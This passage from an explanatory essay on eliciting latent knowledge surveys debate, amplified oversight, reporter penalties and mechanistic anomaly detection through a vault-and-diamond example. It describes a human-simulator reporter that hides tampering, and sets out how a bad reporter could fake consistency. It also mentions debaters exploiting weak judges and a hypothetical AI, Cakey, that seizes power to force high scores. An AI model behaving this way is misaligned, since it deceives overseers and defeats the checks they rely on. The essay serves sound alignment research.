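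A z could also keep the word "diamond" but change its meaning, for example to whatever causes a diamond to appear on the screen. This might simplify the forecasts, since the camera's picture would then depend on one variable instead of two. An operator who adopted this z would sincerely label a photograph taped over the lens as a diamond in the room. Christiano and colleagues consider a change of meaning at least as bad as losing the concept, and worse if nobody notices.

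Another of their examples shows why useful knowledge isn't enough if people can't interpret it. An AI called Cakey learns to bake from the scores that people give its cakes. When it becomes clever enough, it seizes power and forces everyone to give it full marks. Its developers would like its skills without Cakey itself, so they search for instructions that would let people and their assistants bake equally good cakes. The best instructions might be "Run this physics simulation, it's great". People who followed them would get the cakes, but couldn't tell from the simulation whether anyone was still alive in the future it described. The developers would have to translate the simulation into human concepts before they could use it to judge a plan.

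A comment on *notes on learning the prior* argues that developers would need something like a solution to ELK to restrict a model to acting only on knowledge people can interpret. Imitative generalization therefore can't be assumed to supply such a solution, although it might give people a model of the world that they could try to translate.

### The case for stopping at weaker models

Amplification may still work on the models that people build next. Christiano and colleagues write that some people who are optimistic about alignment think ELK may eventually be a problem for superintelligent systems, but hope developers can avoid it for now by training only weaker systems, on tasks that break down into pieces people can understand. They hope these weaker systems could then help solve alignment, or help the world reach a more stable position in some other way.

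Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) take a related view in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans. They assume that gradual increases in computing power and research effort will not produce large jumps in general capabilities. Their methods therefore need to work only for systems that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, not for arbitrarily capable ones. They focus on systems at least as good as 99 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave new risks from superintelligence for later. Developers could use each generation of models, once aligned, to judge the next.

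I think the hard part of this strategy is knowing when to stop.

A system can know far more than people about one subject while remaining weak in others. Shah and colleagues say AlphaFold's intuitive understanding of proteins far exceeds any human's, though AlphaFold is useless for most other work. A human simulator may also give no warning before it fails. If developers ask weaker systems for a better alignment method, someone has to judge whether that method is sound. Christiano and colleagues argue that working on ELK in advance would help, because it would show how far to trust methods such as amplification and would leave less of the research to AI systems that need close supervision.

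### What amplified oversight requires

Google DeepMind groups amplification, debate and similar methods under the name "amplified oversight". Shah and colleagues define its goal as enabling a person to give feedback on a single output from a superhuman system that is as good as if they understood all the system's reasons for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision.

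In one of their examples, an AI writes a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it. But a second AI can point to a flaw in a few lines, and a person can quickly judge whether it is one, because the person already understands what the contract is for and what would count as a flaw. In the vault, the flaw is that the video shows a diamond only because a stored picture has replaced the camera's view. The owner would understand this immediately if told. If an assistant instead points to the predictor unit with the value 0.93, it has shown her the right place, but she still doesn't know why it matters.

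The definition therefore makes ontology identification part of the goal but doesn't provide a way to achieve it. Unlimited reflection won't help the owner if nobody has translated the reasons for her. Shah and colleagues count a system's habits as reasons even if it could not explain them, like the unconscious biases that affect what a person does. They say that some reasons may rest on statistical patterns in a large dataset, or on concepts with no short description in natural language, and that oversight methods should be able to take these into account. They also cite the ELK report for the possibility that better oversight won't be enough and developers will have to change how training chooses between models that fit the data equally well.

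### Experiments with assisted judges

The evidence that assistants improve human judgement comes mostly from tasks where people already have the concepts they need. Shah and colleagues survey experiments up to 2024. In one, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to critique texts such as summaries, and the critiques consistently helped both people and other models find problems. In another, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained models to critique AI-written code, and people who used these critiques caught more bugs than people working alone. In both cases, the assistant pointed out problems that the judge could then recognize.

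Help of this kind can also make people worse judges. Shah and colleagues warn that a person given an answer with a persuasive explanation may defer to the assistant and no longer provide an independent check. This risk is greater when the explanation depends on an unfamiliar concept, because the person has less to compare it with.

Researchers have mostly imitated the gap between people and superhuman systems in two ways. Some hide information from the judge, for example by letting the AI read a story while the judge sees only short quotations from it. The judge lacks facts about the story but can easily understand them when they appear. Others use a weaker language model as the judge. This may capture differences in reasoning ability, but Shah and colleagues note that such a judge may be too weak to follow the arguments, and that the gap between two models may not resemble the gap between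 people and a superhuman system.

Among the surveyed experiments, the one by Rein (2024) comes closest to an ontology mismatch. People with no coding experience judged arguments between language models about code, and the results were mostly negative. The judges lacked some of the relevant concepts, but programmers already have words for those concepts and teach them to beginners. A test of the vault's problem would need a model that relies on a concept nobody has yet put into words, and experimenters who know the right answers by some other means.

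## Debate: two AIs arguing about what a model's concept means

An assistant that teaches a judge something new can also mislead her, and she may have no way to notice. Debate gives a second AI a reason to point out when the assistant is misleading her. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for training AI systems on questions whose answers people can neither find nor check without help.

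### The protocol

The simplest version has two agents, Alice and Bob, and a human judge:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides which agent said the most useful true thing.
5. Each agent trains to maximize its chance of winning, so one agent's gain is the other's loss.

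The agents train by playing against each other, as Go programs do. Once the agents are trained, developers can stop after step 2 and use the answer without holding a debate. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that must be tested in each setting.

In one example from "AI safety via debate", the judge wants to know where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this line of argument, chosen by opponents who each looked for the other's weakest point, and not a full comparison of the two places. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she should lose, because she has conceded that Bob's reply to Alaska was good enough.

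### How one check can settle a long argument

Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody could test roughly 10³⁰ numbers one at a time. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which half. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After 100 rounds a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge's only other work is some addition and subtraction. If Alice's total was right, Bob has no winning reply.

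The same halving works for a long simulation. Alice states the result at the end and at the midpoint, Bob picks the half that contains the error, and they continue until they disagree about a single step.

Irving and colleagues generalize this by replacing the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. With one statement x from Alice, the judge can settle any question of the form "is there an x that H accepts?" This is the class NP, which contains problems whose solutions are easy to check. If Bob may reply with y, Alice wins only if some x survives every y. Longer debates go on alternating in this way:

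∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, can be written in this form with polynomially many statements, so perfect play in a debate solves any of them.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who gets the last step right. Halving a simulation also requires that each step have only one possible outcome. Irving and colleagues offer all this as an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. They also require that when debaters reveal part of something the judge can't see, that part be genuine, which matters a great deal for the vault. For example, a debate about whether a coin landed heads isn't useful if the judge is never shown the coin.

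### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics questions. The dishonest side found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. The researchers countered it with cross-examination, in which a copy of the debater is saved when it makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate has moved on to. In theory, if debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

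Barnes and Christiano found no such remedy for "obfuscated arguments", which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. Their example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose factors nobody knows. The honest debater says it has prime factors smaller than itself, and supports this with a primality test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could say which for every X could factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step in the honest debater's proof is wrong without saying which.

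They don't think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking a proof. For the physics questions, however, they could build dishonest arguments that they couldn't tell apart from honest ones. To build one, they choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong, argue that the claim implies the answer, and repeat. After 20 such claims in defence of a wrong answer, about ten will be false, which is enough to build an argument for that answer.

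Checking steps at random helps little. If one step in a 10,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the debaters' computing power is limited, judges can essentially trust only conclusions that somebody with the same computing power could verify. In the complexity analogy this is the class MA, where a prover supplies a proof and a judge who may use random numbers checks it in polynomial time. In that case the debaters could just write out their proofs in full for a trained checker to go through.

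The difficulty is closely related to ontology mismatch. An expert's concepts can shorten an argument, and the expert may trust them from long experience without being able to derive them from anything simpler. An argument written for a layperson is much longer and takes a different route, so the expert may be unable to spot an error in it. Barnes and Christiano think an expert can justifiably be 90 per cent confident about far more questions than the expert could explain in steps a layperson can verify. A debater that understood the vault through the predictor's concepts would be in the same position as the expert.

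### Two revised protocols

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have proposed two protocols that don't require debaters with unlimited computing power. In the first, doubly-efficient debate (2023), the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, and a dishonest one gains no advantage from using exponentially more, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). But the honest debater must be able to carry out the whole computation in steps that a person could judge. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, this human-judgeable version can be too long for an AI to produce, even when a version with steps that only an AI could judge is short. If the AI's version took a million steps and the human version took the cube of that, the debater would have to produce 10¹⁸ steps. Designers would like to use the short version as a guide,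 breaking it into simpler parts and following only one path down to something a person can judge, but natural ways of doing this run into obfuscated arguments again.

Prover-estimator debate (2025) addresses this by giving the debaters different jobs. The prover divides a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator assigns each a probability. The prover then challenges one of the probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give each of the dishonest claims 50 per cent while denying that both are true. A prover who also doesn't know where the factors are can't expect to gain from challenging either figure, so the estimator no longer has to find the flaw to win.

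The theorem shows that an honest debater can win with computation comparable to its opponent's if certain stability assumptions hold. Roughly, small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion's probability much. A chain of 10,000 steps that all have to be true doesn't meet this condition. If the estimator lowers each step from certain to 99.99 per cent and treats the steps as independent, the conclusion's probability drops to about 37 per cent. A prover with a true claim may therefore lose if its only argument for the claim is fragile.

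Both protocols also need a judge who can settle the smallest claims correctly. For the vault, this raises the question of what those claims would be.

### A debate about the diamond

In this hypothetical example, the search has proposed a plan, and the predictor forecasts footage that shows a diamond. The owner asks whether the diamond will be in the room. Alice says it will and cites unit 4,017 of the predictor, which has the value 0.93. Bob says it won't and cites unit 212, which has the value 0.04. Each claims that the unit it cites represents the diamond's presence.

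Bob is right. The plan uses the unknown transistor effect to freeze the picture, then releases a hatch, and the diamond leaves through it. Unit 212 tracks the diamond. Unit 4,017 tracks whether the diamond is either present or gone in a way no person could detect, so it gives the same answer as a human simulator. The owner can see the values but doesn't know any of this.

| Case | What the owner knows | Unit 4,017 | Unit 212 |
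|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | diamond present | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Open theft | diamond gone | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Staged theft, photograph over the lens | diamond gone | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| The proposed plan | unknown | 0.93 | 0.04 |

Alice first points out that the forecasts have always been accurate. Bob agrees that the camera will show a diamond but says the image will be a stored picture, so the footage is consistent with both accounts.

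Alice then sets unit 4,017 to zero, and the forecast shows an empty pedestal. Bob gets the same result on an ordinary day by setting unit 212 to zero. In the proposed plan, though, raising unit 212 to 1 doesn't change the forecast, because the picture is frozen. Alice argues that a variable that can change without affecting the picture can hardly be the diamond. This is plausible but wrong, because someone has tampered with the camera.

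The clear cases don't help Bob either, because both units match every label the owner can supply, including the one from the theft she staged.

Bob turns to consistency across inputs and produces a second plan that differs only in leaving out one repeated access to the camera's memory. In this plan both units are above 0.95. Bob says the memory access must therefore be what lets the thief succeed. Alice replies that everyone knows such accesses are harmless, and that it would be strange if one could make a diamond disappear. The false account fits better with what the owner already believes.

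Bob can argue that unit 212 fell because unit 38 rose, and that unit 38 means the hatch is open. Anyone can check the first claim by arithmetic. The second is another claim about what a unit represents, so Alice can dispute it as she disputed the claim about unit 212. However far they divide the argument, the owner will eventually have to accept that a number in the predictor corresponds to something in the world. The owner has no rule for judging that claim, whereas even a novice can count the score of a finished game of Go.

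The judge's verdict may then depend on which reading she favored at the start. Suppose she begins by thinking Alice's reading is four times as likely as Bob's. If both readings predict each new piece of evidence equally well, the odds are still four to one after a thousand rounds. For her to favor his reading, Bob needs evidence that is more than four times as likely under his reading as under Alice's.

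Bob may be able to find evidence outside the predictor by asking the owner to repeat the memory access on a spare camera. If the picture freezes, she has learned something about cameras that she can use without interpreting any of the predictor's units. That result would also refute the human simulator's account. Debate can therefore expose a human simulator when the model's knowledge can be divided into facts that people can feasibly test. It's much less likely to do so when the forecasts come from a mass of correlations with no testable parts. Bob also has to know which test to ask for, so he must already have translated some of the predictor's knowledge into words.

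If the owner usually sides with Alice in such cases, training will make matters worse. The owner's verdicts determine the agents' rewards, so both agents would learn to defend unit 4,017 even if they could tell that the diamond was gone.

### Why ARC thinks debate leaves the problem unsolved

Christiano and colleagues believe that debate, like amplification, would leave ELK unsolved even if every other objection to it could be overcome. Either method could still produce a bad reporter that fails only on what people and their assistants haven't learned.

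At one point, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes debate as depending on ELK. In its scheme for putting off hard decisions, a person chooses a delegate, and two powerful AIs could debate the choice for her. Each AI would have to support its forecasts of what happens to the candidates by using ELK to question the model that made them. Debate would help her weigh the answers, but she would still need a working reporter to supply them.

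They also mention an unusual form of debate in which the participants propose whole models of the world and people test these against the training data. A single move would be about as large as the debater making it. This could serve the same purpose as imitative generalization, but it has the same weakness, because the model that fits the data best may contain no diamonds.

Competition is one way to control a dishonest witness, and separation is another. In complexity theory, a weak judge can question two provers separately, as police question suspects in different rooms. Neither knows what the other has been asked, so a false story must hold up under every combination of questions, and in general the provers can't work out such a story even in exponential time. Cross-examination uses the same idea. Christiano and colleagues point out that two separated provers who cooperate can convince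 the judge of many more truths than two who compete.

For ELK, the equivalent is to ask a reporter about many inputs separately and penalize inconsistent answers. But consistency can't identify the truth unless every false story eventually contradicts itself. In the example above, unit 4,017 applies one rule to every case, and the owner's beliefs don't conflict with its answers.

### What defenders of debate can reply

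The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that any answer people rely on will ultimately rest on something a person fully understood. People would defer little to the model and use it mainly as a tool for reaching that understanding. If a debate about the vault ends with a disputed unit, it has not produced that understanding, and the owner should not act on the result.

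Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance and can defend the admission against its opponent. Bob could then argue that nobody can tell which unit represents the diamond, and the owner could reject the plan. The difficulty is to stop admissions of ignorance from winning every time, which would make debate useless. Developers would notice that failure, but they might miss the opposite one, where an agent should have admitted ignorance and its opponent couldn't show that it should have.

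Another reply is that debate doesn't have to work in the worst case. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use. In their sketch, debate training makes the system honest, and the system is used where some errors can be tolerated. According to Elasky and colleagues, this argument requires debate to supply a reward signal that people can trust. It also assumes that training comes close enough to the best way of playing (convergence) and that the agents try enough strategies along the way (exploration), and it makes further assumptions about obfuscated arguments.

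Tolerating occasional errors is a reasonable answer to ARC's strict standard if the errors are scattered, since a company can repeat an experiment that one of its AI systems reported wrongly. It's a weaker answer for the vault, where the search looks for exactly the plans the reporter is wrong about. The assumption about the reward signal is also the one that fails in the constructed debate.

Christiano and colleagues say that if they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would push debate and similar methods as far as possible to improve people's understanding. They think this may have a good chance of catching many bad reporters, especially on inputs designed to be tricky.

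### Experiments with judges

The newest large study supports using debate to help human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements, with three turns each. Across five experiments with 507 participants, non-experts chose the statement they thought was true before and after the exchange. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In consultancy, where a single AI argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

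An accuracy of 57.6 per cent is still not very high for a choice between two statements. The researchers also tested whether reading a debate helped people answer a related question. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which Carro and colleagues describe as a transfer of the benefit, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result is not evidence of transfer. Taking a weighted vote among several people brought accuracy to 65.3 per cent.

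Weaker AI judges gained less. When not told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change. In groups of identical AI judges, a minority gave up its initial answer more often when that answer was right than when it was wrong.

In this study the debaters knew more about the subjects than the judges did, but they argued in ordinary language about things that experts already have words for. Someone who doubts that mirror life raises safety concerns can still understand the claim. The experiment therefore tested debate across a gap in knowledge and skill, and the judges didn't have to accept any new correspondence between a model's concepts and their own.

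Elasky and colleagues tested debate with a judge that could see everything. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five model pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher with debate than when it heard only from the proposer. Debate made no difference in the other two. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rebuttals added no measurable improvement.

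Debate helped when two conditions held. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of treating them as testimony. Elasky and colleagues regard this as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. There was no concept gap here either, because a critic could name an input on which the program fails and the judge could work through it. If the second condition holds more widely, debate is less likely to help the vault's owner. She can check the value of unit 212, but until she can test what it represents, she has only Bob's testimony about its meaning.

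Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters with a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues also credit Kenton and colleagues (2026) with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers want. A model can do this without having any concept that its judge lacks. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared oversight methods in four games. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap, measured by playing strength, but every method became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

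Most of the earlier experiments hid a text from the judge and had debaters argue about it. Debate helped when Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) did this. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave judges the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Some of the gain with hidden texts may therefore have come from the debaters quoting them. Experiments that hide a text from the judge don't test a concept gap.

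The original test by Irving and colleagues had the same structure but used pictures. Two agents saw a handwritten digit, made different claims about which digit it was, and took turns revealing single pixels to an AI judge. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits correctly. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest agent won 88.9 per cent of the time. The agents couldn't lie about a pixel, and the judge had already learned from correctly labelled pictures how pixels correspond to digits. The vault's owner has no such labels for the predictor's units.

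## Choosing a reporter by how it computes its answers

A direct translator and a human simulator can agree on every question that people can label, but they compute their answers differently. Training might therefore favour the direct translator if it penalized something that only the human simulator has to do. Christiano and colleagues propose training the reporter to minimize a sum:

question-answering loss + λ × penalty

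The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. If the labels contain no errors, both reporters have the same question-answering loss, so the smaller penalty decides between them. Each of the five penalties examined makes things harder for a human simulator in some circumstances, but each also has a counterexample.

### Size and computation time

A human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, including how its concepts relate, and a method of inference. A direct translator only needs a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. This suggests penalizing the reporter's complexity, measured for example by the sum of its squared parameters. Developers could even train a separate reporter for a single question, since a translator that only has to identify diamonds needs few definitions, while a simulator would still need the human model to answer well.

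However, the human model has a fixed size, while a translation gets longer the further the predictor's concepts are from human ones. Suppose someone asks how many people are in a room. The definition of a person may be short if the predictor represents solid bodies, longer if it represents molecules, and longer still if it represents atoms or physical fields. Eventually the definition could take more parameters than the whole human model, even in a reporter that answers only this question. Physics has a limited number of levels, so the definition in this example can't keep getting longer forever, but Christiano and colleagues think that translation may already be quite complex for existing neural networks.

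Developers could instead penalize the time a reporter takes to answer. A human simulator has to run inference in the human model for even the simplest question, while a direct translator can look up an answer that the predictor has already worked out. The same objection seems to apply, since a translator for a predictor with 10¹³ variables might have to read a great many of them, but here the simulator's computation can grow too. The simulator does inference as well as it can, and hard inference problems can use almost any amount of computation. The translator saves computation by reusing the predictor's inference, and it could save more as predictors get larger.

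The saving only affects training if the training questions require difficult inference. If quick, rough inference is enough to get all the labels right, the simulator needs little computation. The translator must also be able to answer the difficult questions correctly with less computation than the simulator, which excludes cases such as an unbreakable cipher, where both reporters fail. And there must be no other shortcut that would save the simulator even more time. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever set of questions would meet these conditions, so they considered this penalty more promising than the one for complexity.

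### The robber who steals only if undetected

The predictor computes the forecast video last. A human simulator needs the video, but a direct translator can use variables that the predictor computes earlier. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for the total computation needed to produce the variables it reads. That penalty alone would favor a reporter that reads only the earliest variables and repeats the predictor's work itself, so developers would also penalize the reporter's own computation. In the version that Christiano and colleagues write out, the reporter receives the footage so far, the actions and the random numbers from which the predictor generates one possible course of events. The reporter has to recompute any later variable it uses, so a single penalty on its computation time replaces the two separate penalties.

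Suppose a robber takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips long after the robber has gone. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is missing as soon as it works out that the robber takes it. The human simulator can't answer until it knows whether the screen will rip before the footage ends, because that determines what people will believe.

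The penalty fails against a more careful robber, who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and then goes ahead with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera has been tampered with, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still uncertain. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly could stop and answer yes as soon as it finds any argument that *either* the diamond will be in the room *or* people will believe that it is. This rule gives correct answers in training, where people's beliefs are correct, and sometimes saves time. With the careful robber, it immediately answers yes even though the diamond may be stolen.

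This reporter looks for real evidence about the diamond as well as evidence about people's beliefs, so it is not a pure human simulator. Christiano and colleagues saw some hope in this, because if a penalty forced every successful reporter to contain a direct translator among its shortcuts, people might be able to extract the translator and discard the rest. They suggested using imitative generalization to find the translator in a usable form, but thought the chance of improving the penalties enough for this was below 50 per cent.

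### A reporter that fits only one predictor

A direct translator is like a dictionary for one predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, for instance, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If those variables meant something else, its answers would be nonsense. A human simulator reads only the variables that represent the footage and the actions, so it would work with any predictor that represents these in the same way.

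Developers could penalize a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with, meaning roughly those for which its answers look plausible to people who see the forecasts. Nobody can count these predictors directly, so Christiano and colleagues suggest training a second predictor to be as simple as possible while remaining consistent with the reporter. If the second predictor is much simpler than the real one, the reporter isn't closely tied to the real predictor and gets a large penalty. Developers would also penalize the reporter for its own complexity.

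A bad reporter could get around this by storing a description of the real predictor. It would compare that description with whatever predictor it was attached to, give nonsense answers if they differed, and otherwise behave as a human simulator. It would work with exactly one predictor and take little extra time to run. The description takes up parameters, but it can be short even when the predictor has an enormous number of variables. A model of low-level physics may track countless atoms that all obey a few laws, just as the Game of Life needs only a few rules for any size of grid. The stored description could then take up fewer parameters than a direct translation. The penalty looks more promising when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which Christiano and colleagues call the apparently typical case.

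### Correlations that only a human simulator produces

A human simulator answers each input separately with whatever people would find most convincing, so its answers may look strange when compared across many inputs. For example, it might report tampering in one episode and deny it in another with almost identical actions, because only the first left a visible sign.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a subtler effect. A robber intends to take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops the theft. Across a set of plans, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping it and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the sensors to hide it. Some plans have a harmless-looking feature X, such as repeated access to one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby locations. The predictor has learned that X raises the chance of tampering to 49 per cent. People can notice X but don't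 know what it does, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1 per cent. When X is present, the predictor therefore predicts about a 50 per cent chance that the diamond will look safe, while people expect about a 2 per cent chance.

Suppose someone asks the human simulator about many forecasts with X. In about half of them the video shows a theft, so it answers that the diamond is gone and nobody has tampered. In the other half the diamond looks safe, and people think a successful defence and tampering are equally likely explanations, so the simulator gives each about 50 per cent. Averaged over all the forecasts, a successful defence and tampering each get about 25 per cent.

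The simulator almost never reports both events together, since either is enough to explain what the camera shows. If people treat the two events as independent, they put the probability of both occurring at 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the probability that the diamond looks safe at 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0199. When the diamond looks safe, the probability that both occurred is 0.0001 / 0.0199, or about 0.5 per cent.

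Christiano and colleagues put the simulator's overall probability for each event at 25 per cent and its probability for both at 0.5 per cent. But the 0.5 per cent applies only to forecasts in which the diamond looks safe, which are about half of the total, so the overall probability for both should be about 0.25 per cent. Their argument still holds, because two independent events with probabilities of 25 per cent would occur together about 6 per cent of the time.

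The direct translator, by contrast, assigns a probability of 49 per cent to tampering, 1 per cent to a successful defence, and 0.49 per cent to both, as expected if the two events were independent. The table shows the recalculated figures for plans with X.

| Answer | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering, diamond gone | 24.6% | 48.5% |
| No tampering, diamond safe | 24.6% | 0.5% |
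| Tampering, diamond safe | 0.25% | 0.49% |
| No tampering, diamond gone | 50.5% | 50.5% |

A little algebra gives the general rule. Let h be the probability that people give to the diamond looking safe when X is present, and let a be the predictor's probability. The simulator takes the probabilities that people give to tampering, to a successful defence and to both, and multiplies each by a/h, so that the diamond looks safe as often as the predictor expects. As long as people treat the events as independent, this means that

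P(both) = P(tampering) × P(diamond safe) × h/a

In the example, h/a is 0.0199 / 0.4951, or about 0.04, so the simulator reports both events together about 25 times less often than it would if they were independent. If people instead expected the diamond to look safe more often than the predictor did, h/a would be above 1 and the correlation would be positive. Trainers can estimate h and a by sampling many inputs, and so learn which kind of correlation to penalize. The events may not really be independent. If the vault has the resources for only one of them, for instance, even a direct translator's answers would be negatively correlated. Christiano and colleagues argue that the simulator's answers would still be more negatively correlated whenever a is larger than h.

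### How a bad reporter could hide the correlation

A bad reporter could start with the human simulator's answers and adjust them to remove any correlations that would expose it. In the example, it could give tampering and a safe diamond probabilities of about 29 per cent each, and both together about 8.4 per cent. Since 0.29 × 0.29 is about 0.084, the correlation disappears. These answers still imply that the diamond looks safe in 49.5 per cent of forecasts, so they fit the footage. But they greatly overstate the chance that the diamond is really safe, which is 1 per cent.

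The reporter could even overcorrect and produce a positive correlation, which would make it look less like a human simulator than the direct translator does. Christiano and colleagues had very little idea whether this would make methods based on consistency unworkable.

To adjust its answers, the reporter has to find out where people's expectations are wrong and in which direction. Running the full predictor many times would take a lot of computation, perhaps more than direct translation. But an intermediate model, only slightly better than the human model, might reveal many of the same errors. If the predictor were a trillion times the size of the human model and the intermediate model only twice the size, the reporter could run the intermediate model many times and still use less computation than a direct translator.

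Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because people usually need other grounds for choosing between consistent stories, such as a preference for simple theories that have worked before. They admit that this argument is far from conclusive, and a better consistency check might still give the direct translator a large advantage.

None of the five penalties meets ARC's worst-case standard, but they could still be useful in practice. If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treat a plan as problematic if any reporter described tampering. They would trust that reporter even if all the others disagreed, because a reporter that raises an alarm people wouldn't have raised is less likely to be a human simulator. This reasoning would fail if training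 rewarded any reporter for raising alarms or for disagreeing.

### Looking at why the answers are consistent

The approach they found most exciting in 2021 is to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent, as well as whether they are. For example, people expect that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven, and a successful predictor must have some internal structure corresponding to this expectation. The direct translator's answers meet the expectation because they expose that structure, whereas the human simulator's do so largely because it searches for a story that people would find consistent.

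A reason, in this sense, is a way to verify that the answers are probably consistent. The crudest reason, which Christiano and colleagues call "just because", is to run the whole computation on many inputs and check the results. There should often be a shorter reason. Suppose one unit in the network represents the diamond being in the room at ten minutes, another represents it being there at eleven, and a large weight connects them. That weight could explain why the two answers usually agree.

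Training could then choose a reporter and a reason together, and prefer simple reasons. The human simulator should need a longer reason, because that reason would have to explain both how the predictor's structure produces patterns in the footage and how inference from the footage produces consistent answers. Training might also prefer reasons based on facts about the predictor to reasons based on facts about the reporter.

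A more philosophical version treats the reason as evidence for the hypothesis that the predictor and people model the same reality, and that the reporter correctly matches the parts of their models. A reason supports this hypothesis if a correct reporter would be much more likely to exhibit it than a random one. Consistency is weak evidence when the reporter is a human simulator, because it searches for consistent stories and would give consistent answers anyway.

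Such a test might detect a reporter that only appears consistent, because the reason its answers look consistent would involve its predictions of what trainers check. But Christiano and colleagues couldn't define "reason" in general or say exactly how training should use reasons.

### Checking for the usual reason

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a competition for methods of eliciting latent knowledge. It received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. But during that year ARC's own research shifted almost entirely to reasons for consistency. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the form this idea took.

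Mechanistic anomaly detection tests whether a model produced an output in the usual way. Researchers start with episodes in which nobody tampers with the vault, so whenever the diamond appears to stay in place, it really does. In the model's forecasts for these episodes, millions of pixels form an image of a diamond, different cameras show it from consistent angles, and it hardly changes over time. The researchers look for an explanation of how the model's weights produce this very specific pattern. When the forecast for a new plan shows a diamond, they test whether the same explanation applies, and if it doesn't, they treat the plan as suspicious.

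Mechanistic anomaly detection could avoid the need for translation, since nobody has to know which variable represents the diamond or understand the explanation. *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) compares the method to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its outputs, but notes that anomaly detection doesn't require human understanding.

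Suppose the diamond normally appears on camera because the cameras receive light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. Between two frames of video, a thief replaces the diamond with a fake. The picture stays the same, but only because the thief made the fake to match. Even an atom-for-atom copy would be an anomaly. Atoms in a diamond normally keep their arrangement because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the swap is an enormous disturbance, and the arrangement is the same afterward only because someone reproduced it. ARC thinks it plausible to define "not stealing the diamond" as any action that leaves it on camera for the normal reason.

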